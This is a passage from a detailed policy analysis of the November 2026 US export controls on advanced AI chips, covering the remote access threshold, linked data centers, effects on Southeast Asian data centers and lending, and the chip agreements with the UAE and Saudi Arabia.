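| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2.88 million | 4 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4.32 million | 2 | 3 |

Three GB300 racks draw about 400 kilowatts, less than 1% of the power of a 50-megawatt data center. A small company's ordinary cloud account may not reach the threshold, but any serious AI developer will exceed it.

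For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, Nvidia publishes two 4-bit speeds, about 3.6 million trillion operations per second for running models and about 2.5 million trillion for training them. The first gives a TPP of 14.4 million and the second gives 10 million, so whether a single rack is over the threshold depends on which speed counts as the chip's theoretical peak.

A training run of 10^25 operations would take about five months on 757 H100s at their full rated speed, and about a year in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years even at full speed. A developer that stays within the threshold can train smaller models, adapt existing ones and serve a fair number of users, but it cannot train a frontier model on that cluster in any useful time.

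Because the threshold counts 4-bit performance, it restricts newer chips more than it appears to. Up to 200 GB300 chips or 757 H100s fit within it. At 16 bits, a precision often used in training, the 200 GB300s are together about a third slower than the H100s. A Chinese customer that wants to train at 16 bits without a licence would get more performance from H100s, though its electricity bill would be higher.

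TPP also measures speed, not work done. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below 12 million TPP, while one that rents 800 for a day gets 19,200 chip-hours and exceeds it. A limit on total operations would have been closer to BIS's concern about training, but operators would have had to meter every customer over time, which is much harder to check than a chip count.

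### Adding up sites and customers

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings, so BIS also applies the threshold across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that operate like a single facility because they pool machines, share work and keep copies of the same data. A digital connection between them can be enough. An operator that gives a Chinese developer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites supplies a total of 12.7 million TPP and needs a licence. It would not need one if the sites were separate, because each would supply only 6.3 million.

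It is unclear when sites count as linked. Nearly all data centers have some network connection to others, and cloud providers commonly copy data between sites in case one fails, but the definition seems to require that the sites work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate the computing power for Chinese and other listed customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in public comments.

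The new rule treats pooling as a reason to count machines together, which nearly reverses the 2009 letter. Under that letter, the access restriction did not apply to a provider that pooled its machines so thoroughly that no one could tell them apart.

It is also unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the computing power supplied to all of a data center's listed customers or considers each customer separately. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to power supplied to "companies" and in another to power supplied to "an entity". The law firm Morrison Foerster uses the plural when describing the test, while another firm, Wiley, uses the singular. The difference is large for a provider with many small Chinese customers. Twenty customers with 50 H100s each have less than 0.8 million TPP apiece but 15.8 million in total, which is the figure a cautious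 operator would use.

### What suppliers have to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which the EAR defines more broadly than its ordinary meaning. The definition, which BIS quoted in its 2009 letter, includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. If a chip distributor ships 5,000 GB300s to a new Malaysian company whose one large customer is a cloud reseller owned from Hangzhou, it could hardly claim ignorance on the grounds that nobody had told it in writing what the chips were for.

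In 2009, a cloud provider did not have to ask where its customers came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls part of them, even through other companies. The legal test is narrower and depends only on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A 20% stake held in Shanghai does not settle whether a customer meets that test, but a supplier has to know about the stake to be sure who controls the company.

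The control also covers indirect access, such as when a data center leases its chips to a Singaporean reseller that rents them to Chinese developers. In that case, the data center depends on what the reseller is willing to disclose about its customers.

The control also covers American chips built into foreign-made products, however small their share of the product's value. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product can be outside US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually 25% or less. A manufacturer abroad could in principle build American chips into a larger system and argue that the whole was no longer subject to US rules. Morrison Foerster explain that companies cannot use this argument when anyone in the supply chain knows that the chips will serve listed customers above the threshold. This may make little difference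 for Nvidia's systems, where the chips make up most of the value, but it removes a possible way around the control for large installations with many other components.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops use to choose products to display and social media companies use to choose posts and videos, because it said they do not pose the same threat to national security. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the exemption among the rule's main features. The exemption could be very important commercially, since Chinese shopping and video apps have many users in Southeast Asia and need to run these systems near them.

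The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which a cloud provider often cannot see. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said this was true of its own service. The same H100 can rank videos or train a language model. An operator could ask for a contractual promise or watch for patterns of use typical of large training runs, but a customer with a real recommendation system would have a good explanation for renting many chips. Recommendation systems also increasingly use the same kinds of model as chatbots, so even an honest customer may find it hard to tell which uses are exempt.

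### An example

Consider an invented data center near Manila with 4,000 H100s and a Philippine owner. The Philippines is not among the five countries for which the same rule introduced a licence requirement by destination, so the remote access control can be considered on its own. The operator has four customers and some unused chips:

| Customer | H100s | TPP | Counts toward the 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
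| Bank in Tokyo | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No |
| Singaporean subsidiary of an AI developer in Beijing | 600 | 9.5 million | Yes |
| Trading firm in Hong Kong | 100 | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Online retailer in Hangzhou, for product recommendations | 900 | 14.2 million | No, while the exemption applies |

The two customers that count have a total of 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP. The operator needs no licence, although companies from China use more than a third of its chips.

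Suppose the trading firm then asks for another 60 chips, which would bring the total to 760 H100s and 12.03 million TPP. If BIS combines the customers' totals, the operator needs a licence to supply the extra chips. If BIS counts each customer separately, the developer has 9.5 million TPP and the trading firm 2.5 million, so the operator can supply them without a licence. Refusing three of the 60 chips would keep the operator below the threshold either way.

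The retailer could cause more trouble if it started training a general chatbot on its 900 chips. It would no longer be using them for recommendations, and its 14.2 million TPP alone would exceed the threshold. The number of chips and the name on the contract would stay the same, so the operator might learn of the change late or not at all. Whether the operator had "knowledge" would depend on what signs it had seen and whether it had ignored them.

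Next, the operator leases 500 of its unused chips to a Singaporean-owned reseller. The location of the reseller's own headquarters doesn't prevent the lease, but if the reseller passes 58 or more of those chips on to Chinese companies, the total reaches 758. The operator therefore needs to know where the reseller's customers have their headquarters, and it probably needs a contract clause limiting how many chips Chinese companies can use.

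Finally, suppose that the operator obtains a licence, supplies the extra 60 chips and then orders 500 more H100s for the bank in Tokyo. BIS's wording covers any chips for use in a data center that supplies listed companies above the threshold, not only the chips those companies will use. On a literal reading, the seller would need a licence for the bank's chips as well. That gives an operator a strong reason to put its Chinese customers in a separate, unlinked building, or to do without them. American cloud companies would face the same question, because their exemption from the five-country licence requirement does not extend to the remote access control.

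### Existing customers and past deployments

Many data centers were already renting chips to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026. Those that supplied more than the threshold before that date and want to continue must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The EAR give officials up to 90 days to decide an application, and they can pause that period when they need more information, so an operator that waits until January to apply could miss the deadline. A separate provision gives some shipments that were already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS four weeks to make any changes before the licence deadline.

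The penalty for missing it is unusual. BIS wrote that the data center would "face future export restrictions", not that continued service would be a violation. The likely reason is that an existing rental involves no export, reexport or transfer for which BIS could require a licence. The chips arrived before the rule, and their location and use stay the same. BIS can, however, refuse the operator its next order of chips, which is a serious threat because the equipment ages within a few years. An operator that never intended to buy American chips again would have less to fear, unless BIS put it on the Entity List, the US list of named foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that is usually refused.

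The exemption appears to cover existing recommendation systems, so a data center that serves only a Chinese retailer's recommendation system would not have to apply. In the rule's introduction, BIS states the exemption directly after the 90-day deadline and does not limit it to new customers.

According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past AI data centers that gave Chinese and other listed companies remote access. These assertions matter even for contracts that have ended, because a company that exported chips illegally can face penalties years later, and the general prohibition on using such chips could affect the chips' current owner.

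An operator that rented out chips in 2024 would have a fairly good defence. BIS had stated twice that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and had told providers that they need not ask about a customer's nationality. But BIS based its 2009 opinion on the facts one company had described, and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. That company had asked about customers who stored data or ran set programs, not about one customer taking over most of a data center. The operator's defence would be weaker the more the contract resembled a purchase. If a Chinese developer chose the chips, paid for them in advance and used all of them for their whole working life, BIS could argue that the developer was the real buyer and that the headquarters requirement had applied from the start.

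These questions are harder to settle because BIS did not draft the rule in the usual way. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, ordered and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. Companies must still take questions about linked data centers or old contracts to BIS, which will decide the licence applications. A court may have to decide whether the law allows the control.

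## Southeast Asia: new licences and their effect on data centers

Since 19 November 2026, companies from outside the United States have needed a US licence to bring even one advanced AI chip into Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever their customers are. This five-country licence requirement applies in addition to the remote access control, which covers data centers anywhere if they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The two controls came when data centers and cloud computing made up more than a third of Malaysia's newly approved investment.

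### How Johor became a hub

Johor is the southernmost state of peninsular Malaysia, joined to Singapore by a causeway about a kilometre long. Singapore had long been the region's main location for data centers because of its undersea cables and its many banks and multinational companies. But it has little spare land or electricity, and its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, then allowed only limited additions when it resumed in 2022. Developers found cheaper land and available power in Johor, which is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with little added delay.

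Chinese demand then added to the growth. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes how Chinese companies that could no longer import advanced chips after 2022 leased computing power in Southeast Asia, where data centers could lawfully use those chips. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centers to disclose who uses their machines, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

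Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data center investment in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026, it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9% of the total. For the first nine months of 2026, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) counted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) for data centers and cloud computing across 86 projects, or 35.2% of the total.

These official counts record what companies plan to spend, and a company can delay or drop an approved project. They also suggest that approvals had slowed before the US acted. Subtracting the first 2026 figure from the second gives RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion per quarter in the first half. One or two very large projects could explain the difference, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it is still a reason not to blame the November rule for every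 later fall in investment.

Estimates of capacity differ far more. Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, said on 4 November that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Teoh gives the industry's capacity as 1,400 megawatts, about a seventeenth of that. Peninsular Malaysia's total electricity use peaked at about 20,000 megawatts in 2024, so the minister's figure cannot describe only data centers already running. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) refers to the 117 as approved projects, which would include some not yet built or finished. The larger figure is probably the electricity all 117 could draw if they were complete and full.

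It is uncertain how much of this capacity serves Chinese customers. People in the industry told Teoh that it was about half of the 1,400 megawatts, an informed estimate that the government cannot easily check while operators can withhold their customers' names. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian capacity at roughly 32–63%. This range is so wide that the figure must depend heavily on what counts as a link to China.

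Loan records suggest a smaller Chinese share. The French bank Natixis calculated that syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers, in which several banks lend together, had totalled $48 billion since 2023. Projects with Chinese owners and tenants received $3.6 billion of this, or 7.5%, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The two measures are compatible, because a Malaysian-owned building full of Chinese tenants might count toward the industry's half but not toward the bank's $3.6 billion. Chinese companies may also fund their projects without syndicated loans.

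Many operators would be subject to the remote access control even if the share were much lower than half. Half of 1,400 megawatts is 700 megawatts, and three of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which together draw about 0.4 megawatts, exceed the control's threshold. Some of the 700 megawatts powers ordinary servers, which do not count toward the threshold.

### From a draft for two countries to a rule for five

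In early July 2025, Bloomberg News reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. Officials suspected that intermediaries there were passing chips on to China. Under the draft, companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have continued shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for some months. The draft also included exemptions to protect manufacturing supply chains, and the department planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. The department first issued a rule of this kind 16 months later.

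Malaysia responded within days. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone moving high-performance AI chips of US origin out of the country needed a Malaysian permit. The requirement covered goods in transit as well as exports, and companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Teoh connects the permit requirement to allegations of chip smuggling earlier that year.

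The permit addresses only some of the US government's concerns. It gives Malaysian customs officers a legal basis for stopping a shipment of H100s bound for Shenzhen, if they detect it. It has no effect on a developer in Shenzhen that rents H100s in Johor, because the chips never leave Malaysia. Malaysia also did not begin to license imports, so the authorities had no complete record of arriving chips to compare with exports. In November 2026 the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether companies had re-exported chips.

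The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a licence to export or reexport an advanced AI chip to any of the five countries, or to transfer one within any of them. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it has no exception for small orders. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and elsewhere in the document it called the risk "unacceptable". Its choice overrides the older Country Groups. For example, Singapore, a member of the friendly group A:6, now faces a requirement that does not apply to the Philippines.

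Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain by smuggling. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never explains why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs. It suggests that the reason may be a large data center under construction at the port of Pecém, planned by TikTok, the Chinese-founded video app. If that is right, BIS chose countries partly by where Chinese companies use computing power, as well as by where chips have gone missing. Chinese companies' use of computing power could also help explain why BIS chose Malaysia.

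### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country licence requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster specifies that this company must be the end user or the ultimate consignee, the party that takes final delivery abroad. The exporter, reexporter or transferor, such as a server manufacturer, must report the transaction to BIS, and the buyer will have to provide information about its ownership.

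Under this arrangement, BIS learns where American companies put their chips but does not approve each order. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been stricter, with vetting of the same companies and a 7% limit on computing power in any one capped country. In its summary of the new rule, BIS lists reporting as the only condition of the exclusion.

Companies from other friendly countries are worse off than they would have been under either earlier plan. The AI Diffusion Rule treated a Japanese or German cloud company much like an American one, and the July 2025 draft would have given many such companies a grace period. Under the November 2026 rule, a Japanese company needs a licence for its data center in Johor, while an American competitor next door does not. The risk of diversion alone does not easily justify this difference, since BIS has long counted Japan among its closest partners in export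 control. A preference for American business, or the US government's greater power to investigate and punish companies based at home, would be easier explanations.

The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that the exclusion will favour US cloud firms in Thailand, while other operators face tighter controls and possibly higher costs. The advantage is mainly in avoiding delay. AI chips lose value quickly as new models appear, so if an operator waits three months for a licence, its computing capacity is worth less by the time its machines start.

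### Four operators compared

Suppose several companies in Johor each want to install 2,000 new H100s. Each company's chips would have a combined TPP of 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the remote access threshold of 12 million. The table has two rows for the local firm with American tenants because the answer depends on who owns the chips.

| Operator | Licence before 19 November 2026 | Licence now | Remote access control |
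|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Not required | Not required, but supplier reports to BIS | Applies above the threshold if it has Chinese customers |
| Malaysian landlord whose American tenants own the chips | Not required | Not required, but supplier reports to BIS | Applies above the threshold if the tenants have Chinese customers |
| Malaysian cloud company that rents its own chips to American tenants | Not required | Required | Not triggered if the tenants are the only users |
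| Malaysian cloud company that rents its own chips to Chinese tenants | Not required | Required | Applies above the threshold |
| Chinese-owned company | Required since 2023 | Required | Applies above the threshold |

The US cloud company can order the chips as before, but the exclusion covers only the five-country licence requirement. If the company rents out 758 of the 2,000 H100s to companies based in China, its supplier would need a licence.

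Many local firms are landlords that provide a building, electricity and cooling, while the tenant brings its own machines. When the tenant is an American company, the exclusion should apply because the chips go to that company. The landlord never receives the chips and has little to do with the licence.

A Malaysian cloud company that buys 2,000 H100s and rents them to an American AI developer is probably both consignee and end user, so its supplier would need a licence. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A developer that logs in from California receives no hardware, which is why BIS did not regard cloud services as exports in 2009. A supplier might argue otherwise if one American tenant has exclusive use of every chip for its working life, but a careful supplier would ask BIS first. The two companies could also avoid the question by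 having the tenant buy the chips.

The November 2026 rule affects the local firm with Chinese tenants most. On 18 November it could have bought the chips without a licence and rented them all to a developer in Beijing. A day later it needed a licence because of both where the chips were going and who would use them. If it reserved only 700 for Chinese tenants, it would stay below the remote access threshold, but its supplier would still need the five-country licence. If it already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold, it must also meet the 17 February 2027 deadline.

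Such a firm may have thought it was being careful, because Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, Teoh reports. But 49% of 2,000 H100s is 980, well above the 757 that the remote access control permits without a licence. Any partner with more than about 1,545 H100s could comply with Nvidia's limit and still exceed the US threshold.

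The five-country licence requirement changes little for the Chinese-owned company, because the headquarters requirement already covered its purchases. Under that older requirement, Chinese companies could still rent from local firms, which helps explain why those with Chinese tenants became so important.

### What the governments said

Malaysia chose to cooperate with the US rules. On 18 November, Johari said that data center operators should comply, and argued that the rules would give investors clear direction. He told Malaysian media that the government would ask US officials how licensing and services to third parties would work, and would then inform all 117 approved projects. He also said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants of its data centers had re-exported chips in breach of US rules.

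A few days later, Malaysia had to apply this policy to particular companies, after the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related firms on the Entity List, including three listed under Malaysia. Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that the government was preparing an advisory for operators. According to Mustaffa, the trade ministry then told MIDA to notify operators that they should not host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them services. Malaysia went further than policing its own border by asking its data centers to act on an American list.

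BIS has given governments in the region a strong incentive to cooperate. It says in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and lists import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under the EAR among the possible consequences. Import restrictions would affect exporters that have nothing to do with AI, so Malaysia, which sells a lot of electronics to the United States, could suffer losses well outside its data center industry.

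Singapore argued for better terms. In a joint statement on 17 November, two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities, including about "trusted access" for companies in Singapore (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They also said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' export controls. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) presents the statement as a defence of the country's reputation.

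Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, repeated the request for trusted access at a conference in San Francisco. She pointed out that the American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have continued to expand in Singapore (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Those companies could use the exclusion for their own chips, so Singapore's request matters more for local cloud companies, universities and banks that want to own chips. Neither government had announced a special arrangement by early December.

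Thai officials initially expected little harm. bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that the Board of Investment, which approves and promotes investment in Thailand, said the curbs would not affect the country because the projects it had approved were transparent and its main digital investors were American. The central bank also expected a limited impact, but only under certain conditions, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

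The board's argument fits the rule fairly well, since American investors can use the exclusion. But the argument is about who builds the data centers, while the remote access control depends on who uses them. According to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026), the rule could affect Thai projects through their supply of computing capacity to Chinese companies. The 750 billion baht in planned projects is worth more than US$20 billion.

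By early December, the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy research organisation in Bangkok, was more pessimistic than the Board of Investment. Bangkokbiznews reports that the institute expects the controls to disrupt the same 750 billion baht of projects. It sorts the projects into three risk groups by how much they depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies. This method is better because a national average hides the difference between an American cloud region and a building leased to one Chinese developer. The Board of Investment also has a reason to reassure investors.

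For Indonesia, the most concrete evidence comes from a company and its lenders.

### Loans, leases and unbuilt capacity

Zankore is an Indonesian "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. The telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing it with Nokia and Nvidia. In September 2026, Zankore signed a loan of up to US$3.1 billion for Nvidia chips and cloud infrastructure. Since the rule took effect, lenders including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank have been asking whether Zankore can lawfully import the chips and use them in Indonesia, including for remote customers. The banks' effort to share the loan with other lenders has stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money.

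Reuters attributes these details to people with knowledge of the matter, and the companies and banks either declined to comment or did not respond. The details are plausible given the rule. The exclusion depends on where the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters, so Nvidia's involvement does not qualify the project. Unless Zankore's parent is American, its suppliers need licences even if it has no Chinese customers.

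A second case shows that lenders can still have doubts when a borrower has its headquarters in the United States. PaleBlueDot, a neocloud based in Palo Alto, California, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea intended to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not one of the five countries, so the question is whether the remote access control applies. The answer may depend on what Xiaohongshu wants the chips for. Choosing which posts to show its users could fall under the exemption for recommendation systems, but training a chatbot would not.

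Lenders are changing their contracts as well as asking questions. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may demand proof of a US licence before releasing money to buy chips. He expects data center operators to ask tenants who will use the computing capacity and to require them to report changes in ownership or use. These would be new obligations for tenants in Malaysia, where the law has not required operators to disclose their users.

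Lenders could also cancel a loan that a company has signed but not drawn if the company fails to get a licence for the chips. Purush points out that an operator could lose a major customer as well, and still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest.

The licence requirement may also make the chips worth less as loan collateral. It covers transfers within a country, so a bank that seized 2,000 H100s from a bankrupt operator in Johor could need a licence to sell them to another Malaysian company. The bank could sell them to an American company without a licence, but it might get a lower price because there would be fewer possible buyers. Nvidia has offered some customers guarantees and support for the resale value of their equipment, which could reduce that risk.

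Some lenders in Malaysia paused data center financing before BIS announced the rule. Teoh reported on 13 November, three days before the announcement, that banking executives thought about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers were on hold and expected delays of up to six months. The executives know the local market, but their estimate is an impression, not a count of deals. It also reflects the Megaspeed investigation and the expectation of new controls, so measuring the rule's additional effect will require later figures.

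Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers from January to 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data provider Dealogic. Only the last two weeks of that period fall after the rule took effect, so the figures are too early to show how it affected lending. Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders had become more cautious but had not left the market. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy in Johor, described investors to Mustaffa in similar terms. He expected trouble mainly for projects that rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply.

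Shipments of Nvidia servers to the region have also been interrupted, according to Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026). Some interruption was likely even for buyers who will eventually get licences, since a supplier has to stop shipping and apply first.

In the most extreme forecast, up to half of the data center capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built. The forecast comes from one unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia. He told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity from local grid companies, half of it for Chinese clients. They would have done this to fix the price early, expecting that the profit could exceed any penalty for leaving the power unused.

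He may have reached the number by assuming that Chinese clients would take half of the future capacity. That half would disappear only if none of them got access under a licence and nobody else took their place, so the number is a worst case. His account of how operators book electricity also weakens the forecast, because some of the reserved capacity was speculative and might have stayed unbuilt even without a US rule. Speculative booking may also help explain the 23,500 megawatts.

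None of these reports identifies a data center in the region that has been cancelled because of the rule, which is unsurprising after a few weeks. Companies usually try to replace a tenant or obtain a licence before they abandon a building, and existing contracts with Chinese customers can run until February without a licence. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that Malaysia's industry already faced questions about financing and returns before the announcement. A company that cancels a doubtful project next year may therefore blame the US rule even if the project had other problems.

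### Which facilities may be spared

Data centers with American owners, or with American tenants that own their chips, have the best prospects. They may even gain if Chinese customers leave, because American cloud companies can fill the empty space with new chips, which they can import without a licence. US companies were the largest source of foreign investment approved in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Those totals cover every industry, so they do not show how much vacant data center space American companies would want.

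The controls should have little effect on facilities that mostly store data, host websites or run ordinary business software, since the processors they use are generally too weak to be covered. Some of the 1,400 megawatts in Malaysia must belong to such facilities. Industry sources told Mustaffa that established data centers with existing clients and a broad range of services were less exposed than those built around AI.

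They also mentioned cloud services for social media and online shopping. The exemption for commercial recommendation systems only partly helps here, because BIS attached it to the remote access control and not to the five-country requirement. A Malaysian operator can keep using any number of its existing H100s to recommend products for a Chinese shopping app. If it wants more chips for the same customer, its supplier still needs a licence under the five-country requirement. An American operator in Johor could add those chips without a licence under either rule.

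Operators that already have their chips and do not serve Chinese companies above the threshold can also keep operating. They will face difficulty later, when they want to expand or replace their equipment. An operator with 2,000 H100s installed in 2024 could probably rent them out for several more years, at falling prices, while American competitors install newer machines.

The most exposed projects are local ones that have signed up Chinese AI developers but have not yet received their chips. They need one licence to obtain the chips and another to serve the customer, and their banks may withhold funding until they have both. If BIS refuses, the developer will probably look for computing power elsewhere, and the owner will still have the building and power contract but will need to find a new tenant.

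## The Gulf: chips supplied under agreements between governments

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips since November 2023, three years longer than most buyers in Southeast Asia. The requirement gave the US government bargaining power. Since May 2025, the two Gulf governments have offered investment in the United States, security guarantees and reduced ties to Chinese suppliers, and the US government has approved chip exports in return. The UAE got better terms, because its government agencies and ten named companies can import the chips without a licence, while every buyer in Saudi Arabia still has to apply for one.

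### What each side offers

The Gulf states have cheap energy and a great deal of money, but China is their only source of leading AI chips outside the reach of US law. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States must add computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, and that it is doing so mainly in the Gulf. The agreements also bring customers to American companies. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the partnerships as an attempt to put American suppliers of chips, cloud services and AI models at the center of the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's plans.

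Investment is the Gulf states' largest commitment. In March 2025, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Pledges of this size usually include projects that investors would have carried out anyway, and official totals can be imprecise. In the Federal Register, BIS values the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That would make the UAE a bigger direct investor than Japan, so the figure probably includes shares, bonds or pledges.

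The US government also wanted Gulf companies to give up Chinese equipment. Its main concern was G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. It agreed to remove the equipment and sell the shares, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the State Department was still hinting at concerns about technology transfers to the UAE in 2025, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei.

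Finally, both countries had to accept American security conditions on the chips themselves, which the US government has not published.

### The agreements of May 2025

Donald Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the week his administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to all three. On 15 May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in advanced technology. The framework provided for a 1-gigawatt AI data center as the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The full cluster would have more than three times the capacity of all the data centers in Malaysia, which industry sources put at 1.4 gigawatts.

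G42 is developing the 1-gigawatt part, called Stargate UAE, with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, which is to supply GB300s. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the whole campus would be the largest of its kind outside the United States once complete.

The White House said that the UAE had also agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the Abu Dhabi data centers.

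The main Saudi company involved is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in the same month. Nvidia announced that it would first sell Humain 18,000 GB300s, then several hundred thousand chips over five years.

None of this changed the EAR, so each supplier still needed a licence under the 2023 rules. The official policy was to presume approval, but applications took months, and political officials decided when the chips could be exported.

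### The first licences

American companies were the first to receive licences. In October 2025, Bloomberg News reported that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE under the May framework, after the Emiratis presented concrete plans to invest in the United States. The licences covered American companies' projects in the UAE but did not include G42. Microsoft said in November that it had received licences in September for chips with the computing power of 60,400 A100s, or about 300 million TPP at 4,992 TPP per A100.

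The order made sense for security. If something goes wrong at a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi, the US government can question, fine or prosecute a company based in the United States. With G42, it would have to rely on the Emirati government or cut off further supplies.

G42 and Humain received their approvals on 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the two companies as regional rivals, and the US government gave them identical terms. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Each GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the total for one company was

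35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

This is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s and is 175 times the 12 million TPP at which the remote access control now applies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped a vetted national operator at 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 4.27 billion a year later. The Trump administration had dropped the caps as too restrictive, yet its first approvals for the two Gulf companies were of the same order of magnitude.

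The approvals were also much smaller than the companies had hoped. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain announced on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 over three years. Just Security calculates that 35,000 chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, Stargate UAE would need about 350,000 chips and the whole Abu Dhabi campus 1.75 million.

Just Security gives two accounts of the timing of the approvals. The Commerce Department reportedly held back until the UAE made progress on its investment pledges, which fits the terms of the May framework. The approvals also came after the UAE's national security adviser paid about $500 million for a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. The sequence does not show that the purchase influenced the decision, and the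 US government also had strategic reasons to approve the chips. But officials negotiated privately and published no criteria for the quantities, so outsiders cannot easily rule out that influence.

### The security conditions

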